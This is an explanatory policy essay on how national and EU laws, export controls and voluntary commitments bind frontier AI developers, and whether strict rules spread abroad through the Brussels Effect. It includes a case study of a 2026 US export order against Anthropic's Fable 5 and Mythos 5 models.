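# How AI Companies Shape International Rules, and How National Laws Bind Them First

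## Who can make rules for an AI company

A frontier developer, or AI lab, is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American developers, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the Chinese ones. These companies offer their models across much of the world, but almost all the laws that bind them come from individual countries, US states and the European Union. No worldwide body can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model.

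A law passed in Brussels or Sacramento can change a product used in Nairobi, and a company in San Francisco can lobby over a law in Brussels or help draft a technical standard that many countries later adopt. Two terms help track who is acting on whom. A developer's home state is the country where it has its base, staff, assets and leadership. A host state is a country or bloc where a foreign developer offers its models, so the EU is a host state for OpenAI.

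### Why a treaty reaches a company only through a state

A treaty is a set of promises between the states that ratify it. It usually affects a company only through national law, whether the state passes a new law to carry out the treaty or already has a suitable one. However, some constitutions let courts apply a treaty clause directly if it is precise enough, and international criminal law applies to individuals. The largest exception is the EU, whose members gave it the power to issue regulations, such as the AI Act, that bind companies without any further national law.

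The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the treaty that comes closest to regulating AI developers. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Nearly every duty in it begins with "Each Party shall", and the parties are states and the EU. Under Article 3, if a company runs an AI system on behalf of a public authority, the state must apply the convention to that activity as it would to its own. If the company acts on its own account, as a developer selling a chatbot does, the state must "address risks and impacts", but it can choose between applying the convention's principles to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to national security work. It also mostly exempts research on systems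 that are not yet available for use, so even this indirect duty largely doesn't cover a developer's unreleased models.

The drafters had considered a stronger convention. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) compared the published drafts and found that the earliest ones covered AI activities by "public or private actors" and gave individuals concrete rights, such as human review. The July 2023 draft dropped both features. Civil society groups blamed the United States, which took part in the talks as a non-member. They may be right, but the negotiating positions are confidential, and Stoyanova could not document what any one state had asked for. The choice of a loose "framework" convention dates back to a 2020 feasibility study, which reasoned that detailed duties might be premature, that rigid ones might obstruct innovation,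 and that states would sign a looser text more readily.

States have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention but have been slow to ratify it. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if the other four came at the end of December 2026, the treaty's waiting period means it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

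The ratification changed very little for companies that sell in the EU, because the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private actors through the AI Act, which was already law. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies, but it has not ratified the convention. Teige (2026) reported in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the Norwegian government was still preparing a national AI law in November 2026. Until that law exists, the declaration imposes no obligations on Norwegian companies.

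Once in force, the convention will have little power to make states comply. Parties must report on the measures they have taken within two years of joining and periodically after that, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention sets no fines, and any party can leave on about three months' notice.

### Three holds on a developer

A government may be able to make an AI company follow its rules if the company is based in its jurisdiction, sells there, or depends on something there.

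A home state can question a developer's executives, seize its assets, and forbid it to export a product. Few governments are in that position, and most only host developers based elsewhere. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) says that up to the end of 2024 only a small number of nations and large technology companies had the money and data to build foundational models. It cites an estimate of total AI investment that put the United States at $763 billion, China at $97 billion, and France and Germany together at $46 billion. The figures are nearly two years old and investment is only a rough proxy for who builds frontier models, but the imbalance is clear.

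A host state has power over AI companies because they want to sell to its customers. Article 2 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that this includes OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can escape this power by leaving the market, or by releasing a model there late or not at all, but it gives up revenue by doing so. The state's power therefore depends on how valuable its market is, and a small country that copied the AI Act word for word would not gain the EU's bargaining position.

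A government can constrain even a company that is neither based in its country nor sells there, if the company depends on something the country provides. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few firms in a few countries can design those chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them. The United States requires licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, which constrains Chinese developers even if they have no American customers. The Netherlands has similar leverage because the makers of the most advanced chips rely on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Governments also have some leverage over the data centres they host, through permits and electricity, and because the buildings cannot be moved. But this leverage is blunt. A government can cut off supply or attach conditions to it, but either gives the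 buyer a strong reason to look for a substitute.

The holds often overlap. The United States has all three over OpenAI, while the European Union's hold comes mainly from OpenAI's customers there. South Korea makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, but its AI law relies on the sale of services to Korean users, not on that dependence.

### Kinds of rule, and what follows a breach

Governments and companies both use the word "rules" for instruments with very different consequences for a company that ignores them.

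The AI Act is binding law, and it lets the European Commission demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. Having these powers does not guarantee that the Commission can enforce them against a foreign company.

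A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can rewrite when it likes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on what model capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A company that breaks such a promise loses some reputation and perhaps some customers. Regulators cannot punish the breach itself, although they may be able to act under consumer protection law if the promise misled the public.

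The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, and the European Commission states that it "does not impose obligations". The obligations come from the AI Act and apply to signatories and non-signatories alike. Signing gives a developer an easier way to prove that it complies, because the Commission then concentrates on whether the company is keeping to the Code. The law firm AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider that does not sign must show other adequate means of compliance. A signatory that ignores the Code commits no separate offence, but it risks losing the easier way to prove compliance and being found in breach of the Act. The Commission promised to treat signatories with incomplete measures as acting in good faith for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026.

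A technical standard is an agreed specification, usually written by a standards body, for something like risk management or system testing. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract requires it. Laws often instead presume that a company that meets the standard also meets the law. A company that departs from the standard then has to prove compliance some other way, much like a company that has not signed the Code.

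This arrangement can give a voluntary document a good deal of power over a binding one. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those firms use in hiring or credit assessment, by more than a year. Teige reports that the Norwegian government's consultation paper attributed the delay to common standards, guidance and national supervision taking longer than expected.

Promises can also become legal duties over time. California, for example, now requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which was previously voluntary.

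### The main rules in December 2026

| Jurisdiction and measure | Who it binds | Main duty | Date it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers on the EU market, wherever they have their base | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; for the most advanced models, also address systemic risks | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
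| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Developers of models above a computing threshold, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models offered in the state | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Not yet: signed December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027 |
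| US federal: export controls on advanced AI chips | Exporters of the chips, including some foreign manufacturers | Obtain a licence before shipping to China and other restricted destinations | October 2022, with many changes since |
| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services | Providers that serve the public in mainland China | Keep to content rules; pass a security assessment and register the algorithm if the service can sway public opinion | 15 August 2023 |
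| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Companies whose AI products or services reach Korean users, including foreign companies | Tell users when they are dealing with generative AI; manage the risks of the largest models | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |

The American federal row differs from the others because export controls govern who may receive chips, not how a developer tests a model or what it publishes about it. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so federal law has not displaced, or "preempted", the state laws.

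The European Union amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

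### Two meanings of "first"

People who follow AI policy often say that national regulation (counting the EU as national) binds developers first. This can mean that national rules came earlier than international ones or that they bind developers more strongly, and the evidence for each claim is different.

The claim that national laws bind AI companies first is true of timing if only binding rules count. China's measures have applied since August 2023 and the EU's rules for AI models since August 2025, while the Council of Europe's convention does not yet bind anyone. The EU's rules took effect first even though the Council of Europe took up the idea of an AI treaty in May 2019, almost two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The claim is false if non-binding texts also count, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly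 rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019.

National law comes first in force, meaning that it can compel a company that does not want to comply. This is correct as a description of legal powers because, as the convention illustrates, a treaty has force only through the states that carry it out. However, the existence of a legal power is weaker evidence than its use, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. A country can also legislate before everyone else and still have too small a market, and too little that developers need, to make a foreign company change anything.

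People disagree about which governments have the most power over AI companies, and how much the companies direct that power. One view is that strict laws in large markets spread abroad through the products of companies that obey them, a pattern called the Brussels Effect when the laws are the EU's. Another is that a developer's home country has the most control, because it can reach the developer's leadership, assets and exports. Many developers and some officials argue that the companies should help write international rules because they know the most about the technology. Critics see this as regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

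## The view that strict national laws spread through the companies they bind

A strict law in a large market can change what a company does in places that have no such law. The political scientist David Vogel described this pattern, now known as the California Effect, in 1995. He found that trade could push standards up as well as down. Critics of free trade had expected a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. California had many customers and strict consumer and environmental laws. Manufacturers had to meet those laws to sell there, and making everything to the Californian standard was often cheaper than running two production lines. Buyers in other states then got products that met that standard, even though their own legislatures had not required it.

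In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU has this influence worldwide, in fields from competition law to privacy, without needing treaties or sanctions. A foreign company would often prefer a weaker rule, but it obeys the EU's because losing its European customers would cost more. It may then find that following the same rule everywhere is cheaper than following a separate one in Europe.

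A regulatory spillover is any effect that one jurisdiction's rules have on conduct or law in another. The spillover is de facto when a company applies a rule in places where the law does not require it, and de jure when another government copies or adapts the rule in its own law. Bradford expects de facto spillover to encourage de jure spillover. A company that has already paid to meet an EU rule has a reason to ask its home government to impose the same rule on rivals that sell only at home.

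### Bradford's five conditions, applied to AI

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives five conditions for a government's strict rules to spread abroad through companies: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products or conduct that are costly to split between markets. The first four only give a government power over what foreign companies do in its own market. Companies apply its rules elsewhere because following different rules in each market is costly.

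**Market size.** A company weighs how much business it would lose by leaving a market and how easily it could replace that business. Bradford's example is an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It affected Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost none. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, used AI spending, software sales and GDP to estimate the EU's share of the world market at between 15% and 22%. These estimates are old and cover AI of every kind. Still, an American frontier developer with customers worldwide would lose a great deal of business by leaving a market of roughly that size, much more than a Chinese developer that earns most of its revenue at home.

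Regulatory capacity requires both expertise and the power to punish. The AI Act provides the power to punish, but expertise is harder to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that the Commission's 2021 draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for any large dataset. The Commission also expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 extra staff to enforce the draft. The AI Office is now in charge of general-purpose models, so their developers deal mainly with one regulator instead of 27.

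**Strict rules.** The EU's rule can spread only if it is stricter than other countries' rules on at least one point. If two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different point, a company that cannot make separate versions of its product may end up obeying the stricter rule on both, which is more than either government asked for. This could happen to a developer covered by both the AI Act and the new laws in California and New York. But the overlap also leaves less room for the EU's rules to spread, because a developer that publishes a safety framework in California is obeying Californian law.

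The theory also assumes that a company can obey all the rules at once. China's content rules are poorly suited to worldwide use, and Siegmann and Anderljung noted that many international companies already sell a separate product in China. Finally, the theory assumes that a government will keep wanting strict rules, but the EU's decision in July 2026 to postpone its high-risk rules suggests that its preference is less steady than that.

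Bradford argues that a strict law spreads only if the people or things it regulates cannot easily move elsewhere. If the EU taxed financial trades heavily, traders could move their business to another financial centre, but 450 million consumers will not emigrate to get a different product. AI fits this condition fairly well. A developer cannot escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act applies to sales in the EU wherever the seller is based. It can, however, launch in other countries first and in the EU later, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to do. Bradford thought companies would rarely leave the market altogether, but a delay of a few months costs far less than leaving, so companies will probably choose it more often.

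**Products that are costly to split.** Bradford describes three reasons why a company might be unable or unwilling to treat Europe separately:

- The reason can be legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which the American authorities had cleared. The deal died everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay apart in another.
- It can be technical. Google found it difficult to isolate the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its practices worldwide.
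- It can be economic. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product.

Companies can easily vary other products and practices by region. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and a multinational can give its European staff longer holidays than its American staff. By 2014, Bradford listed even cars, a standard example of the California Effect, as divisible, because manufacturers had begun to use different technologies for different emission rules. She warned that technical obstacles to dividing a product may not last, since companies have a reason to invent ways around them.

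Some parts of an AI product are easier to vary by country than others. The core is a set of weights, the numbers a developer produces by training the model with very large amounts of data and computing power. Making a second set for Europe is expensive. After training, the developer adds filters, instructions, an interface and account settings, which it can vary by country at little cost. A rule should therefore be more likely to spread if it affects the weights than if it affects these additions.

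### One version, two versions or none

In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung turned this last condition into a comparison of costs. They were writing about the Commission's draft, which did not yet contain rules for general-purpose models. A company facing a new EU rule first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU version everywhere or keep a second version for other markets.

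They also widened some of Bradford's other conditions. They added the structure of the industry, because a rule can spread only through companies that sell in several countries, and a few large companies can more easily settle on the same policy. They considered customers outside the EU, who might dislike a product designed for European rules or might see compliance as a sign of quality.

Suppose a developer makes a profit of $2 billion in the EU before paying to comply with a new rule. Complying in the EU costs $50 million, and applying the rule in the rest of the world would cost another $30 million. If the rule affects training, making a separate version for the EU means training a second model, which costs $200 million. If the rule concerns a feature that the developer can switch off by region, a separate version costs only $5 million.

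| Choice | Cost if the rule affects training | Cost if the rule affects a switchable feature |
|---|---|---|
| One version worldwide | $50m + $30m = **$80m** | $50m + $30m = **$80m** |
| Two versions | $50m + $200m = **$250m** | $50m + $5m = **$55m** |
| Leave the EU | **$2,000m** in lost profit | **$2,000m** in lost profit |

The developer stays in the EU in both cases. It applies the training rule worldwide, because $80 million is less than $250 million, and it applies the feature rule only in Europe, because $55 million is less than $80 million.

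The developer pays the $50 million for compliance in the EU whether it keeps one version or two, so that amount does not affect the choice between them. The choice depends on whether applying the rule elsewhere costs less than keeping a second version. The $2,000 million affects only the decision to stay in the EU. A large market can therefore make a company obey a rule there without making the rule spread.

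The $30 million is the hardest figure to estimate in practice. It includes any sales the company loses because customers elsewhere prefer a product without the European restrictions. If those losses pushed the figure above $200 million, the developer would train a second model. The figure also grows with the number of users if the rule requires human work. Siegmann and Anderljung compare this to content moderation at Facebook, where between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators worked, according to one 2021 report. But the figure could be close to zero, or the company could even gain, if foreign customers trust a product more because it meets EU rules.

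### Why duties on training and testing should spread more than duties on features

Siegmann and Anderljung use "forking" for the point at which a company splits one product into two. A company that has to fork early, when it collects data or trains the model, must pay for most of the work twice, while one that can fork late changes only the finished product. In 2019, for instance, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

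If a national law restricted which data a developer could use for training, the developer would have to train a second model to avoid following the rule in other countries, and repeat this for each new generation.

A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in the EU has tested the same weights that it sells in Brazil or Kenya. It pays for the test once and can apply the result elsewhere at almost no cost. If the test finds a serious fault, the company will also struggle to repair the model only for Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that an American court might ask why a company had left a known fault in the product it sold in the United States. They also suggest that a company might instead keep its products separate so that a fault in the European one would not count as evidence about the other.

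Internal procedures should spread for similar reasons. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Savings of this size give a large company little reason to run two systems.

A company can limit documents to one jurisdiction more easily than it can limit the work behind them. For example, a developer can write a technical file for the AI Office and show it to nobody else. Users in other countries may still benefit from the testing, but their governments and researchers learn nothing from the file. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would often share such documents anyway, because some customers would value them and few would object. That seems more plausible for a description of a model's accuracy than for a list of its dangerous capabilities.

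The argument about training and testing has two limits. First, a rule may seem to concern the model itself, but if a developer can satisfy it by filtering the model's answers or by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that changes how a finished model behaves, then it can make a separate version for the EU late and cheaply. Whether developers can do this is largely an empirical question, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. Second, EU testing duties give a developer no reason to test a model that it never offers in the EU.

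### What Siegmann and Anderljung forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecasts on a draft of the Act and called their conclusions tentative. They thought de facto spillover was most likely for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Manufacturers usually design one device for the whole world, and a second version could mean repeating expensive safety studies. They thought spillover was unlikely for AI in policing, border control, schools and credit scoring, where the buyers are governments or the markets are mostly national. They expected little spillover from the Act's bans, since a company can withhold a banned product from the EU and still sell it elsewhere.

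For general-purpose models, their forecast was "likely for some". It depended partly on whether the final Act would cover these models and whether compliance would require changes early in development. The Act now covers them, but only some of its duties would change how a developer trains a model.

Their most confident forecasts concerned high-risk rules that the EU has since postponed, so there is little evidence yet to test those forecasts. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), an early measurement, found little influence from the Act and reported that the French company Mistral was the only provider whose privacy documents cited it. However, developers would not normally describe their safety testing in privacy documents.

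Siegmann and Anderljung also forecast some de jure spillover and described four ways it could happen. A government might copy the EU's law because it looks suitable, or the EU might promote its approach in international bodies. Companies that already comply might lobby for similar laws elsewhere, or the EU might make trade or other benefits depend on them. They thought simple copying was the most likely, especially by smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU. They considered it more likely in China than in US federal law, because China had often used EU laws as models.

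Their evidence on lobbying casts some doubt on Bradford's account of how de facto spillover leads to de jure spillover. They found that researchers had demonstrated this sequence for only one EU measure, an environmental management and auditing scheme. They also warned that a similar law elsewhere does not prove EU influence, since two governments may respond to the same problem in the same way. California, for example, passed a law in 2018 that required some bots to identify themselves, three years before the Commission proposed a similar duty.

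### Engler: the effect depends on the type of system

In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, the policy researcher Alex Engler made a narrower forecast. He expected the Act to have a strong global effect on AI in factory-made products, because a second production line is expensive. He expected the same for international platforms such as LinkedIn, whose recommendation systems learn from a single worldwide network of users and are hard to divide by country. But he noted that software is much easier to vary than a production line, so a company that builds separate hiring tools for different employers and languages could follow the Act for its European clients and skip the expensive parts for everyone else.

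Supporters of the theory can accept nearly all of this, because Bradford had already said that divisible products would not spread EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung cite Engler and agree with him about platforms. A frontier model is harder to place in his scheme, which did not include general-purpose models. The model's weights are more like LinkedIn's network, since one model serves users in many countries, while the products other firms build on it are more like the local hiring tools. EU rules could therefore spread through the model but not through the applications.

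Engler expected most websites with chatbots to tell all their users that they were talking to an AI system, because adding a notice is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because showing the notice only to Europeans is trivial too. In terms of the worked example, both costs are close to zero, so the theory doesn't firmly predict which option a company will choose. The company's reputation or its users' expectations could decide the choice.

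Engler also questioned whether the EU would write the rules that spread. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones. Foreign companies and governments can take part in that work, so the EU might require that rules exist without deciding alone what they contain. De facto spillover could still occur, since a company may apply the resulting standard worldwide. But the industry could have helped to write that standard, so its spread would not show that the EU got the rule it wanted.

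### Almada and Radu: a law can spread along with its faults

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the AI Act to spread and worry about the result. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power, and they have not given it a general power to protect fundamental rights. The Commission therefore based the Act mainly on the EU's authority over the single market and modelled it on product safety law.

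Product safety law usually treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a machine that may injure its operator, but less well for a right such as equal treatment, which is hard to express as a number, or for small harms that accumulate. For example, a hiring tool might slightly lower the scores of one group of applicants. No single rejection would look severe, but if thousands of employers used the tool, it could shut people out of a profession. The Act also states many requirements in general terms, so AI providers and private standards bodies have to decide what those requirements mean in practice.

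A country that copies the Act would copy these weaknesses. Almada and Radu add that the EU might make the weaknesses harder to correct, because it was pushing for the Council of Europe's AI convention to follow the Act's approach. The EU later declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which fits that concern.

One reply is that the Act was never meant to protect rights by itself. In the EU it operates alongside data protection and anti-discrimination law, and other countries can pass such laws too. This defends the Act better within Europe than it defends the Act's spread, since a government that copies only the AI Act does not get those other laws. Another reply is that the objection is weaker for some of the dangers of frontier models. Testers can roughly estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon and how bad the result could be, and product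 safety law was designed for this kind of risk.

Neither reply disputes the main point. The theory explains why companies and governments might adopt a rule, and Bradford says she is not asking whether strict rules are desirable.

### Crum: governments may learn from one another instead

Bradford's later book *Digital Empires* (2023) suggested that AI could be the next field for the Brussels Effect. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that any one government will set the standard. He draws on the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments that share a problem and do not know what works try different rules and borrow from one another. Their laws may become more alike over time, or stay different where their circumstances differ. Crum puts the Brussels Effect and experimentalist governance on a spectrum and places the AI Act nearer to the latter.

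He argues that AI differs from earlier digital technology in three ways. Privacy law dealt with fairly familiar harms, while the risks of AI are much less certain. AI companies may also want regulation, because it helps customers trust their products. The AI market may become less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. He adds that the AI Act is mostly procedural and leaves much open to revision, so it does not look like a finished world standard.

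These points are more persuasive about governments than about companies. A legislature that is unsure which rules work has good reason to wait or to copy only parts of the EU's law. A developer with European customers has to comply in the meantime, and whether it offers one version of its product or two depends on costs, whatever other governments are learning. Procedural duties may even spread more easily than detailed ones, because a testing process is a fixed cost that a company prefers to pay once. Companies can therefore spread some EU practices while governments choose their laws from several legal models.

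Crum's point about concentration matters more to the market theory. If many small or local firms adapt models for their own countries, fewer companies will apply a European rule outside Europe. A few international developers still make up the frontier market, so the objection is stronger for the applications built on their models.

Crum also describes a political change that Bradford's theory did not allow for. In 2014 Bradford called foreign governments "passive spectators" with little power to stop EU rules from spreading, and expected the main limits on the EU to come from inside it. Crum reports that after Donald Trump's re-election the US government aligned itself closely with American technology companies and objected to EU digital rules and penalties. By 2025 this pressure, together with complaints from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider pausing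 the AI Act's implementation. A foreign government that persuades the EU to weaken or delay a rule can keep the strict version from spreading without changing any company's calculation.

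## The view that a company's home government has the strongest hold

The US government has pressed the EU to weaken its digital rules, but it can also more directly affect which AI models Europeans can use by giving orders to the American companies that build them. A European regulator can set conditions on the sale of an American model in Europe, but the US government can stop the sale altogether, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

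The argument for the home state is that a developer can avoid a host state's rule by giving up some revenue, but it can't easily leave its home state. A wilful breach of US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. Security officials can also issue orders by letter, without the consultations and notice periods that precede most market regulation. A host state can't reverse these orders. The EU, for example, can force a model off its market, but it can't make an American company supply one that the US government has forbidden it to export.

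### Farrell and Newman on control of networks

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why some governments can exert this kind of pressure far beyond their borders. It describes the world economy as networks of banks, computers or firms, joined by ties that carry money, information or goods. New members tend to connect to the members that already have the most ties, since a payment system, for example, is more useful when everyone else is on it. A few members therefore become hubs. Many hubs are in the United States, and they are hard to replace because a rival has to persuade a large number of users to move at once.

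Businesses build hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funding, and in 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

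Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a hub from the market power behind the Brussels Effect. A government with a large market can deny a foreign company access to its own customers, while one that controls a hub can deny people in other countries access to one another or to a service they all depend on. To use a hub this way, a government also needs suitable institutions at home. The United States could collect information from its internet companies, for example, but in 2019 Farrell and Newman thought it lacked the legal means to make those companies cut off other countries.

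The leading American AI models fit this account fairly well, because people in most countries use them through servers that a few American companies control. The June order was an attempt to use export law as the missing mechanism.

### From a voluntary scheme to an order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security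 Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But that limit applies only to that section and did not affect the government's existing export powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

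Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both versions for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees but not lawful permanent residents. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

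Anthropic could not apply a nationality rule to a shared online service. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The problem extended beyond its own accounts because other firms had built the model into their products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee might be using it through a coding tool without logging in to Anthropic. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order still allowed to use them. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reported that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models.

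The government's stated concern was national security. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government feared that attackers could use it. The two sides disagreed about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, who said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results. It later published tests to support this, although it was judging a complaint against itself.

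Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said that this order met none of those conditions, and that applying the order's standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

The Commerce Department eased its controls in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that on 26 June the department let a list of American companies and government agencies, along with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and access began to return the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find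 security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic's own list also included promises to give designated US agencies earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and share its reports on misuse with the agencies before publishing them.

These promises give the US government information as well as control. Anthropic can see misuse by customers in many countries, and it now tells the US government about it first. This is a much milder form of the panopticon effect than the bulk surveillance that Farrell and Newman describe.

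### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. It is unclear whether US law treats this as an export.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence, without first making a public rule. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The department cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on military intelligence. That regulation covers users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to every foreign nationality.

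For people inside the United States, the department relied on the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that this would probably fail, because the regulations do not treat sharing machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it.

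Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, though he wrote a day before the letter became public. He thought export law could plausibly cover a model's weights, and perhaps particular answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. But a control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, and a ban on all foreign use would need proof that the company's filters did not work. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the question unresolved.

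On 12 June, Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, despite disagreeing with it and having reason to question its legality. A host state with much clearer legal powers would be unlikely to get a faster response.

### How this spillover differs from a Brussels Effect

The US government required Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5. Their loss of access was a regulatory spillover, but not a de facto one, because the company had no choice.

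The order let Americans keep using the models, but Anthropic chose to cut off their access too because separating them from foreigners was impractical. Bradford's condition about products that are hard to split worked in an unusual direction here, extending a rule about foreigners to people in the home state.

The two kinds of spillover also affect foreign users differently. If a company applies an EU safety rule worldwide, a user in Kenya keeps the product, which may become safer, whereas a US export ban leaves that user without it. Foreign governments have no vote on either rule. After a Brussels Effect they can still pass a different law for their own market, but no Canadian or European law could have brought Fable 5 back in June.

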